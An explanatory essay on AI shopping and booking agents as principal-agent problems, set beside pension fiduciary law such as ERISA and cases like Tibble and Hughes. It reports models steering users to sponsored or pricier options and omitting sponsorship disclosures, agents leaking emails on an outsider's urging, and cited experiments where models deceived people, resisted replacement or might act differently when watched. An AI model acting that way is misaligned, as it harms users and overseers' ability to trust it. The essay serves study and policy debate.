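*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the company's interest conflicts with the user's. The researchers had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant. In the system prompt, they asked the model to prioritise airlines that paid the company a commission, but left the decision to the model. A user then asked for a flight on a given route and date, and the model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and picked the sponsored airlines at random to cancel out any brand preference.

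Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Rewording the system prompt made no detectable difference.

The models also treated users differently according to how well off they seemed. They recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users with privileged backgrounds and 49% of those with disadvantaged ones. When the models reasoned before answering, the figure for privileged users rose by 17.5 percentage points. The figure for disadvantaged users fell by 9 points, but that drop was too uncertain to count as a clear effect.

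In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of trials. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops, but when the models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory lender 71% of the time.

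Wu and colleagues also fitted a formula much like Kurz's to the models' choices, with one weight for the user's gain and another for the company's. They varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but much less consistently to the commission. This may be partly because some recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly make them recommend it more. Still, many models seemed to favour a flight mainly because the prompt asked them to, however little the company stood to earn. Lower commissions might therefore weaken a deployer's reason to write such a prompt without changing how a model responds to it.

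An honest company can't always fix this by giving its agent better instructions. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many improved, but often only partly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight, often doing so more than 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning became much less likely to recommend it, even when told to put the company first.

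The travel blog post View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* argues that the study mostly shows that models follow instructions, as one would want. It notes that the researchers treated the cheapest flight as the best one, although a wealthy traveller might prefer a better airline, and that users didn't ask about sponsorship. The objection about price is weaker than it seems, since the researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random. The experiment shows that a deployer who wanted to steer people could often do so with a sentence or two of instructions, but the post is right that it doesn't show that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini steer their actual users.

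The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Research on the products people actually use is scarce. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most earlier work on AI shopping advice used questions written by researchers and models accessed through developer interfaces.

Users may be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated experiments of this kind on twelve models, adding a user request for a table that was about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The sponsor's advantage disappeared in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. However, the user has to know to ask for the table and has to read the reply. The request helps much less with an agent that buys things on its own, and a table can't include sellers that the deployer left out of the search.

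A second AI could do the checking, but the sponsor's influence may affect it too. *The Illusion of Choice* tested assistants that drew on planted sources and were instructed to present the evidence misleadingly. People who relied on them made correct decisions up to 50 percentage points less often. For AI agents deciding on a person's behalf, the drop was up to 28 points. The tasks were artificial and had known right answers, but the results suggest an agent would catch some of what people miss.

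### Schwab's automated adviser

The evidence is firmer for robo-advisers, an older kind of automated service. In June 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, brought a case against three Charles Schwab companies over a robo-adviser called Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. The service charged no advisory fee but kept between 6% and 29.4% of each client's portfolio in cash. Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

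From 2015 to 2018, Schwab told clients that it used a disciplined method to decide how much cash to hold, and that the service sought the best returns. According to the SEC, Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount of cash depended on how much money Schwab wanted to make. Schwab agreed to pay $187 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

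Suppose a client had $50,000 with Schwab, including 10% in cash. If Schwab's bank paid 0.5% on the cash and earned 2.5% by lending it out, Schwab would make $100 a year. If the cash could have earned 5% in the rest of the portfolio, the client would be $225 a year worse off, equivalent to a 0.45% fee on an account with no advisory fee.

Schwab decided how much cash each type of portfolio would hold, and its software applied those allocations, so the company didn't have to bias any individual recommendation. This also made the case easier to investigate, because every account showed its cash holding and the company had kept its analyses. A language model's choices vary from one conversation to the next. To show that a deployer was steering people, an investigator might have to repeat the same request hundreds of times, as Wu and colleagues did, or obtain the system prompt.

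### What might hold deployers back

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that ChatGPT clearly labels them, and that people on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans don't see any. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised not to "accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. Because this promise is so specific, a single leaked system prompt showing that OpenAI had broken it could do the company great damage.

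OpenAI also has a financial reason to keep its promise. With $3 billion a year in ad revenue and 1.2 billion weekly users, it earns about $2.50 a year per user from ads. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, as much as the ads for 96 average users. This comparison is rough, because many users live in countries without the ads or pay for a plan that has none. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists subscriptions, business services and developers' fees as its other sources of income. A company that gets most of its money elsewhere has a lot to lose by biasing its answers for advertisers.

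The balance could change. The rate of ad revenue tripled between August and early December, and a company that takes a cut of its users' purchases could earn far more than $2.50 from each of them. The promise about ChatGPT's answers also doesn't clearly cover which shops an agent can buy from, or how hard it tries to talk someone out of buying.

Competition should help too, since a rival can attract customers by being more trustworthy. The CMA calls trust "a competitive asset". But this works only if customers can tell which agents are loyal and can switch to them. The CMA warns that people may find it hard to move an agent's memory of their preferences to another company.

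Competition can make the problem worse. In Bubb and Warren's model, employers compete on wages, which workers notice, and save money on the pension defaults that workers overlook. Suppose a user spends $6,000 a year through an AI agent. A loyal agent charges $120 a year and always finds the best offer. Another agent charges no fee but steers the user to offers that cost 3% more. The второй agent costs the user $180 a year in higher prices, but most people would compare only the fees. The company with the loyal agent would lose customers unless it could prove how much it saved them.

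It is easier to prove that an AI agent overpays on some purchases than on others. Anyone can look up the price of a kettle or a flight, so journalists and rival companies can expose an agent that regularly pays too much. This would be much harder with insurance or a pension, where a higher price may buy something better.

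## How an AI agent's learned aims depart from the user's

An AI agent can fail its user even when nobody profits from the failure. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office, which its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month. The model's instructions included "Your task is to generate profits" (quoted in Willison, *Project Vend*), but the shop lost money. According to Anthropic, staff goaded the model into selling them goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

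The agent's generosity most likely came from its training, not from any payment. Developers train models like Claude to help the person in the conversation, who in a shop is usually the customer rather than the owner. The model's learned objective, meaning what its behaviour tends towards, was apparently closer to pleasing people than to making a profit.

### From a wish to an action

Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her a cheap flight to Chicago. She also needs to arrive before a noon meeting, and she would pay $20 more to avoid getting up at 4 a.m. She has told the agent only a small part of what she wants, partly to save time and partly because she hasn't thought about the rest.

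An AI model learns what counts as a good answer before the user writes to it. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. For some tasks, they automatically check whether the model finished the job. Either way, the training signal covers only what the rater or the check can observe. If one answer recommends a $91 flight in a single line and another recommends a $140 flight with a thoughtful explanation, a rater who doesn't look up the fares may well prefer the answer with the more expensive flight.

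Different tendencies can also earn the same ratings. A model that recommends what the user asked for and a model that recommends what similar people usually buy would give the same answer to most requests. Their answers would differ when a rich person asks for the cheapest flight. If training included few requests like that, the developer can't tell from the ratings which kind of model it has.

While working, the agent reads the woman's request together with the deployer's instructions, her emails and any web pages it visits. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that a model processes all this text in the same way and cannot securely verify who its user is. They cite a case in which agents disclosed 124 emails, some with bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. That person had no authority over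 the agents and offered them nothing.

### Why people can leave things unsaid

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't state what should happen in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people make mistakes, courts can't enforce some promises, and working out every case in advance costs too much. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) attributes incomplete AI objectives to the same causes: designers make errors, some things people value are hard to measure, and engineering is expensive.

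They draw on an earlier comparison by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who argued that incomplete contracts between people work as well as they do because law and culture fill the gaps. A decorator who has agreed to paint a room white doesn't paint over the light switches, even though the contract never mentions them. If the decorator did, a court would probably rule that the contract implied leaving them alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed building AI that can work out such unwritten terms the way people do.

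Language models have since become fairly good at this, because they learn from text that people wrote. An agent looking for the cheapest flight will probably avoid one with a 14-hour stopover. But an agent that can supply missing terms can also add one the user never intended, such as "as long as it's comfortable", so it can read too much into an instruction as well as too little.

### What happens to the things an objective omits

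Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled an agent whose objective includes only some of the things its user cares about. The agent raises its score on that objective as far as it can, but resources are limited, so more of one thing eventually means less of another.

Take a user who wants cheaper home insurance. Let *x* measure how cheap a policy is and *y* how well it covers the house, with 0 as the worst possible value of each. The user values the policy at x + y, and insurers offer any policy for which

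x² + y² ≤ 100

The current policy has *x* = 4 and *y* = 8. The user tells the agent to find the cheapest policy, so the agent's score is *x* alone.

| Policy | Cheapness (x) | Cover (y) | Value to the user (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Cheaper, with the same cover | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Cheaper, with a little less cover | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Very cheap | 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| Cheapest available | 10 | 0 | 10 |

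At first the agent helps, because the current policy is a poor deal. After that, each saving reduces cover by more than the last. The agent ends up with a policy that covers nothing, which is worse for the user than the original, even though the agent's score has risen from 4 to 10. The numbers are adapted from the paper's example of a website that recommends content, where the designers care about four things but tell the system to pursue only two.

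The user's loss is limited here because cover can't fall below zero. The paper's main theorem deals with omitted things that can fall much further, as when a policy leaves someone exposed to enormous debts. If something the objective omits can fall far enough, the agent will eventually push the user below any given level of value, however low, whatever search method it uses. The theorem requires, roughly, that pushing any one thing too far is always either impossible or bad for the user.

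These are strong assumptions. A real shopping agent compares some offers and stops, so it may never reach the bottom row of the table. The summary of reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, noted a concern about how well the paper's results apply to real settings. But the example gives a reason not to count on better technology, because a more thorough agent with the same narrow instruction would get closer to the bottom row.

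In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the manager's effort is limited, but here the limit is the range of policies on the insurance market. Even an agent that never tires can't buy a policy that is both the cheapest and the best.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to prevent the loss. One is to stop the agent from changing anything left out of its objective. In the example, it would have to keep cover at 8, so it would stop at *x* = 6, where the user's value is 14. This method requires somebody to know what the agent should leave alone. The other is to keep revising the objective. A user who saw cover falling could tell the agent to improve it, then go back to price. Combining the two methods leads, in theory, to the best policy, with *x* and *y* both at about 7.1. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several works that consider limiting how hard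 a system pursues its objective.

Revising the objective works only if the agent acts slowly enough for the user to react. Pension trustees usually have time to correct a fund's instructions, though some British trustees left savers in long-term bonds for too long. An agent can commit someone to a year of bad insurance in a few seconds, so the user needs to see the policy before the agent buys it.

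### More expensive recommendations for richer users

The most detailed evidence of agents reading too much into a request comes from *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 325,000 trials with 13 models. The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, who covered every combination of good or bad finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood.

Each user asked for a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan in Colorado or a PhD programme in computer science. The agent searched a fixed list of 200 options and recommended five. The flights cost between $91 and $883. Users either stated no preference or asked for the cheapest option, the best one or one below a set price. Nobody told the agent to consider the user's wealth, but in most trials it could look up the user's profile or open their emails.

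The table shows how much more the agent's recommended options cost, on average, for the 16 users with good finances than for the 16 with bad ones. In these cases, the agent could look up the whole profile.

| Model | Flight | Health insurance, per month | PhD programme, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Too few valid answers |
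| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every domain where they gave enough valid answers. The $284 gap between rich and poor users in insurance adds up to about $3,400 over a year. Most of the gap came from recommending more expensive options to rich users. Compared with the recommendations of an agent that knew nothing about the user, flights were $85 more expensive for rich users and $51 cheaper for poor ones. Insurance was $172 more expensive for rich users and $14 cheaper for poor ones, though the $14 difference was not distinguishable from zero.

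Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that such a gap doesn't by itself show harm. A rich traveller might prefer business class, and a human travel agent might make the same guess. The runs in which users asked for the cheapest option are better evidence, because those users had ruled that guess out.

In those runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 for rich users and $128 for poor users. In a typical failure, an agent read three emails about money and recommended a $601 business-class ticket when a $91 ticket was available. The gap between rich and poor users was much smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($20). So the model with the largest gap overall mostly did as the user asked when the request was explicit. The averages cover five recommendations, so even an agent that always obeyed might average more than $91, but its average would be the same for rich and poor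 users.

The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that some take "cheapest" to mean the cheapest option that suits a person of the user's means. A dollar limit worked better, bringing the gap close to zero for most of the capable models but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap shrank partly because flights that cost between $91 and $200 can't differ by more than $109.

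Users can't easily protect themselves by hiding information. When the researchers blocked the financial part of the profile, the gap on flights for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from $198 to $4. But blocking the user's employment made some gaps larger. On insurance, the monthly gap rose from $122 to $171 for GPT-5.5 and from $284 to $317 for Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers think this happened because the models relied more on the financial information that remained.

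Agents could also work out a user's wealth from ordinary emails, such as one about a tax return. With no profile and the whole inbox of ten emails, the gap on flights was about a third as large on average. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $59 with the whole inbox but $248 when it could open only two emails. Agents with such a limit may open the emails about money first. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both money emails first in 97% of the trials with this limit. When agents could read only the subject lines, the gap disappeared.

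These users were invented, either rich or struggling, and each made a single request. Most real users are somewhere in between, so the gaps would probably be smaller for them. The researchers also didn't test whether an instruction to ignore wealth would help. The behaviour isn't inevitable, since GPT-5-nano found the financial information but made little use of it when recommending flights.

Across users, recommendations from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models were highly correlated, even though different companies had trained the models. Comparing agents might therefore miss the problem, just as comparing pension funds can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. A deployer that takes a percentage of each sale would also earn more from this tendency without having asked for it, and would have little reason to look for it.

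### Agents that shop and bargain

An agent can also have a tendency that benefits nobody in particular. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose one.

All three models preferred products in the top row, but GPT-4.1 also favoured the left-hand column, Claude the middle columns and Gemini the right-hand side. The paper's estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the one at the top left about 37% of the time, three times as often as by chance. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference. The effect also persisted when the agent received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

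The models sometimes missed an obviously better product. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When the only difference was that one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 29% of the time. These mistakes did the user little harm, and newer models made fewer of them. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the cheapest product more than 63% of the time when it was discounted by 1%.

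Sellers can exploit such tendencies. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the shopping agents. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's sales in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain in market share was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points. However, the agents were less likely to choose products with a "sponsored" label. The models that Wu and colleagues tested often recommended sponsored flights, but the researchers had asked them to in the system prompt.

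*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation built by Microsoft researchers, puts agents on both sides of the market. Customers' agents look for a restaurant or a building contractor, ask the businesses' agents questions, receive offers and pay. The best models got customers close to the best possible result, but only when the search tool worked ideally. Their results got much worse as the market grew.

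Every model had a strong tendency to accept the first offer it received. Answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. This weakens the case that agents will overcome people's inertia, because these agents often didn't compare offers even though doing so takes them little effort.

### Agents that run shops

Anthropic's shop improved in its second phase. The company gave the agent a newer model and software for keeping customer records, and put another AI agent above it as chief executive. According to The Decoder, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks became rare as the trial went on, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic changed several things at once, so the trial doesn't show which of them made the agent less generous.

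Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the trial, has since opened businesses to the public, growing from one machine to shops and cafés within a year (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). In San Francisco, an agent called Luna received $100,000 and an instruction to open a store and make a profit (Ryan, *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?*). Human attendants serve customers while Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Luna also bought more candles than the shop needed, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

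A second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches.

The eggs and the tungsten cubes both cost the owner money, but for different reasons. Mona seems to have pursued the right goal without understanding the kitchen. According to Anthropic, the office shopkeeper was so eager to satisfy customers who wanted metal cubes that it quoted prices without doing any research, some of them below cost. Better models should make fewer mistakes like Mona's, as they already do when comparing prices, but greater ability doesn't reliably remove a tendency such as eagerness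 to please or steering by wealth. In Priyanshu and colleagues' study, the gap on flights rose from $13 for GPT-5-nano to $74 for GPT-5-mini and $107 for GPT-5, though it was slightly lower for the newer GPT-5.5.

### Does a model have interests of its own?

Principal-agent theory normally describes people, who want money, leisure or a good reputation. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that a model has no such interests, because people program its objectives. A conflict can still arise if the objective leaves something out, if the principal can't observe what the system does, or if several people with a stake in the system want different things. On this view, the office shop lost money because nobody had specified well enough that pleasing customers came second to making a profit.

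Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, disagree. They point to experiments in which models deceived people or resisted replacement, although nobody had given them these goals. If training can produce goals that conflict with the principal's, and the agent has information the principal lacks, both conditions for a principal-agent problem hold. Rauba and colleagues would therefore use remedies that economists designed for people, such as screening agents before giving them work, monitoring them, and changing the rules so that agents benefit from being honest.

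Either account can explain why an agent recommends expensive flights to rich people. Priyanshu and colleagues assume nothing about intentions and measure only how the recommendations change with the information the agent receives. The difference between the accounts matters for testing, though, because a model with goals of its own might behave well during a test and differently afterwards, while one that merely has a gap in its objective should behave much the same whether or not anyone is watching.

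In the shopping experiments, the agents' behavior looks more like habit than strategy. The agents openly steered users according to wealth, and largely stopped when they couldn't see the user's finances. The experiments that Rauba and colleagues cite mostly put models in artificial situations meant to create a conflict, such as imminent replacement. LaCroix's account therefore seems sufficient to explain how agents behave in ordinary shopping. Assuming the same of every future agent would be risky, because tests are most likely to miss a strategic model.

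### One principal or several

Cheong and colleagues object to the comparison on legal grounds. American agency law treats each relationship as one between a single principal and a single agent, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on everyone in the chain behind it, and the user can't see most of what the others contribute. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call companies and advertisers "shadow principals" when they influence an agent whose user believes no one else controls it.

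Pensions weaken this objection, since savers also depend on a chain of several parties. Cheong and colleagues accept that human arrangements often involve such chains, but the law can still divide them into pairs of parties. This is harder with an AI agent, because the developer's influence goes deeper than any instruction. A consultant can advise a fund manager, and a fund company can offer the manager a bonus, but neither can rewrite how the manager reasons, as a developer does to a model every time it trains a new version.

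Pay also works differently for a model. A fund manager can start working towards a new bonus as soon as they hear about it. Money doesn't motivate a model, and Cheong and colleagues note that liability can't deter it either, since it has no assets or reputation to lose. A payment or fine can change the model's behaviour only if it leads the company to change the training, instructions or tools. The company may want to fix a problem but not know how. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, some became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight.

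An AI agent is much easier to investigate than a fund manager in one respect, because researchers can rerun its decision with one fact changed. Priyanshu and colleagues could give a model the same request and the same 200 flights and change only the user's finances. A fund manager can't forget an earlier decision and make it again, so Pool and colleagues had to rely on whatever comparisons the pension plans they studied happened to offer.

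One repetition isn't enough, because a model's answers vary. If an agent misses the cheapest product 9% of the time, a test with 100 purchases could easily find a rate of 4% or 14%. The result also applies only to the version tested. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the bottom row of products, while the official release that replaced it preferred the top row. A trustee who has watched a fund manager for ten years has some idea what to expect next year, but a shopping agent may have run on a dozen different models in that time.

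## Legal duties of loyalty and care

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) allows American workers who believe their employer chose a bad pension fund to sue. It also makes the people who run private-sector pension plans fiduciaries, who are legally required to act loyally and with care in the workers' interest. Researchers at Stanford have proposed a similar duty for the companies behind AI agents.

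### What ERISA requires

The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to act "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries". The duty of prudence requires the care and skill of someone familiar with running such plans, so an employer can't use inexperience to excuse a bad choice. Fiduciaries must also spread the plan's investments to limit the risk of large losses.

ERISA bars a fiduciary from using the plan's money for its own benefit or taking payments from a firm that does business with the plan. It also bars the plan from buying services from firms it already has ties to, including its own administrator. Without exceptions, the ban on buying services would make it almost impossible to run a plan, so ERISA exempts necessary services at a reasonable price.

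Fiduciaries who break these rules must repay the plan's losses out of their own pockets and give up any profit they made.

ERISA's duties are hard to avoid by contract. Wiedenbeck (2018) explains in *Untrustworthy* that an ordinary trustee can turn down the job, or accept it only if the trust's founder agrees to relax the duties. ERISA voids any agreement to relax them, and it assigns them according to what people do, regardless of their job title or contract.

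Under ERISA, a party is a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions, such as controlling the plan's money or giving investment advice for a fee. A consultant who recommends funds is responsible for the recommendations, but not for mistakes in the accounts. The manager of a mutual fund doesn't become a fiduciary under ERISA just because a plan invests in the fund, although other laws apply.

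An employer is a fiduciary when it chooses the default fund, but not when it designs the plan. Courts count setting up, changing and ending a plan as design, including setting the formula for matching contributions. The default contribution rate is usually considered part of design too. ERISA therefore does little about the incentive Bubb and Warren describe for employers to save money by keeping the default rate low.

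### British trustees and governance committees

In a trust-based scheme, one of Britain's two main kinds of workplace pension, trustees hold the savings for the members. They must avoid conflicts of interest, invest with care and use their powers only for the scheme's purposes. The scheme's rules can't excuse them from liability for careless investment. Members of a single employer's scheme normally nominate at least a third of the trustees. In a master trust, which serves many employers, most of the trustees must be independent of the company that runs it.

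In a contract-based scheme, each worker has a contract with an insurer or another provider, and there are no trustees. Since April 2015 the financial regulator, the FCA, has required most of these providers to set up an independent governance committee. The committee must have at least five members, and most of them, including the chair, must be independent of the provider. It assesses whether savers get value for money and must act in their interests.

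If a committee thinks the default fund is too expensive, it can complain to the provider's board. If the board does nothing, the committee can go to the FCA or tell employers and savers. It can't cut the fee or replace the fund, whereas trustees can dismiss a fund manager. The provider also appoints and pays the committee's members. A company that runs AI agents could easily set up a committee of this kind, but the committee would need access to the company's tests and instructions to be much use.

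### How American courts have applied the duty

Tibble v. Edison (2015) was about a pension plan that held retail shares in several funds when it could have bought cheaper institutional shares in the same funds. The plan belonged to Edison, a California power company. If the annual fee on retail shares is 0.25 percentage points higher, a plan with $100 million in them pays an extra $250,000 a year and gets nothing in return.

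Workers sued Edison in 2007 over funds in its retirement plan, but Edison had added some of them in 1999, and ERISA allows at most six years to sue over a breach. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that fiduciaries have a continuing duty to monitor a plan's investments and remove bad ones, even if they chose them carefully. A worker can therefore sue over a recent failure to do so, even if the original choice is too old to challenge.

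In Hughes v. Northwestern (2022), university employees sued over high administrative fees and expensive versions of funds. A lower court had dismissed the case partly because the plans also offered cheap funds the employees could have chosen. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning, because fiduciaries have to judge each fund for themselves and can't excuse bad funds by also offering good ones. But the Court also told judges to respect the range of reasonable choices a fiduciary might make.

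In Cunningham v. Cornell (2025), employees of Cornell University claimed that their retirement plans had paid too much for record-keeping, and relied on ERISA's ban on buying services from firms with ties to the plan. Cornell argued that the employees had to show from the start that the exemption for reasonable services didn't apply. The Supreme Court unanimously held that employees only have to plausibly describe a banned transaction, and the employer then has to show that the services were necessary and the price was reasonable. The Court acknowledged that this could let weak cases through, and pointed to ways for judges to dispose of them early.

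In Anderson v. Intel, former employees object to Intel's decision to put hedge funds and private equity into its pension funds. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine ERISA Pleading Standards* (2026) explains that the Court must now decide whether workers who complain about poor returns have to name a "meaningful benchmark", a comparable investment that did better. Suppose a fund with 60% in shares earned 6% in a year when one with 90% in shares earned 9%. The first fund's manager may just have taken less risk, which could have been sensible.

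The lower court ruled for Intel. According to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases, the court held that workers must plausibly allege a flawed process and can't rely on poor results alone. According to Sidley's *ERISA Litigation Update* (2026), one of the court's judges, Marsha Berzon, added that workers can also point to other signs of a flawed process.

The workers call the benchmark rule a "poor proxy" for prudence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel Workers Savage 401(k) Benchmark Rule in High Court Brief* (2026). October Three's *Supreme Court grants certiorari in Intel hedge fund litigation* (2026) reports that they also argue the rule protects the worst decisions, because an investment may be so unusual that nothing comparable exists. This is a strong objection, particularly if more default funds start to hold private assets. But without a comparison, a judge would find it hard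 to tell whether poor returns came from a bad decision or bad luck.

The Labor Department sided with Intel in July (PLANSPONSOR's *DOL Backs Intel in 'Meaningful Benchmark' Supreme Court Case*). The Court heard the case on 6 October 2026, and several justices seemed to favour requiring a comparison (Law360's *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit*). The Court had not ruled by early December. A win for Intel would probably do little to stop cases like Tibble, in which the benchmark is a cheaper version of the same fund.

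### What the lawsuits changed

Some settlements have been large. In 2015, Lockheed Martin agreed to pay $62 million and Boeing $57 million to end cases about their pension plans. In 2023, General Electric agreed to pay $61 million to settle a case about its use of its own investment funds in its employees' plan. Part of the money goes to the workers' lawyers, and a settlement doesn't establish that the employer broke the law.

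The lawsuits' effect on fees is less clear. Target-date funds became much cheaper while fee cases were becoming common, but fees also fell on funds that people bought outside workplace plans, where employers have no duty under ERISA, and low-cost index funds were spreading across the market. The lawsuits probably did most to reduce overcharging that was easy to prove, such as a plan paying retail prices for a fund that had a cheaper institutional version.

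Wiedenbeck thinks the courts have quietly weakened ERISA. They exempt plan design from fiduciary duties, and they defer to a fiduciary's decisions if the plan's documents give the fiduciary discretion to interpret them, as nearly all now do. This deference can protect even a company insider with a conflict of interest. The employer writes those documents, and because writing them counts as plan design, it owes workers no duty when it words them to reduce its own exposure. Wiedenbeck concludes that workers have only "weak property" in their benefits.

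Employers complain that the duties are too strict. Wiedenbeck notes that benefits specialists were already calling ERISA's rules "overkill" in the 1970s. In the Intel case, an employers' group argued that judging investments with hindsight encourages expensive lawsuits that harm savers (PLANSPONSOR's *American Benefits Council Urges Supreme Court to Reject ERISA Claims*). Fear of lawsuits can make employers too cautious, as it did when many chose cash-like default funds.

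These complaints are mostly about different parts of the duty. Wiedenbeck's best examples involve conflicts of interest, whereas employers mainly fear lawsuits over honest decisions that turned out badly. Courts could be strict about conflicts of interest and lenient about honest decisions. The rulings in Hughes and Cunningham, both later than Wiedenbeck's article, made it easier for workers to get a case started, so the courts haven't moved only in the employers' favour.

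The duty of prudence concerns how a fiduciary decides, so employers protect themselves by keeping good records. *3rd Circ. ERISA Ruling Stresses Process Over Perfect Returns*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Nixon Peabody, draws this lesson from a 2026 case involving Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory company, and says that employers who "can show their work" should be safe. This standard is fair to careful employers whose funds do badly, but it could also reward collecting consultants' reports more than choosing a good fund.

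### Who counts as an adviser

Americans have argued for years about when a person who recommends a pension investment becomes a fiduciary. Under a 1975 rule, the adviser must give individual advice regularly and for pay, and both sides must understand that it will be a primary basis for the client's decisions. Someone who persuades a worker to move an entire pension into a new account when changing jobs may escape the duty because they give the advice only once.

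Two attempts to widen the definition have failed. In 2018, an appeals court struck down the first, from 2016. Two federal courts in Texas blocked the second in July 2024, before it took effect, and the Trump administration later stopped defending it. This left the 1975 conditions in place.

Those conditions would help a company that didn't want its AI to count as an adviser. The company could tell users not to rely on the answers, and argue that each conversation was a separate event. That second argument would be harder to make for an agent with continuing access to someone's pension account. The company might also say that it charges nothing for advice, but ERISA covers indirect payments too, possibly including commissions.

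### Stanford's proposal and Senator Warner's bill

Genasci Smith and colleagues, at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, propose a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers. It would apply when an agent acts for a user with delegated authority, whether or not anyone had given advice. It would cover only the delegated task, a limit they model on ERISA's phrase "to the extent". They want Congress to start with health care and finance, where professionals already have such duties.

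Proposals for a fiduciary duty covering AI agents would place the duty on companies rather than on the AI itself, because software isn't a legal person. Proponents don't expect courts to impose this duty under existing agency law, which requires the principal to control the agent directly, so Congress or a regulator would have to create it.

The proposal contains four obligations, which overlap only partly with ERISA.

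| What companies would have to do | Closest rule for American pensions | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent | Many providers must disclose their pay to the employer | The AI company would disclose to the user, who has no employer or trustee to read it |
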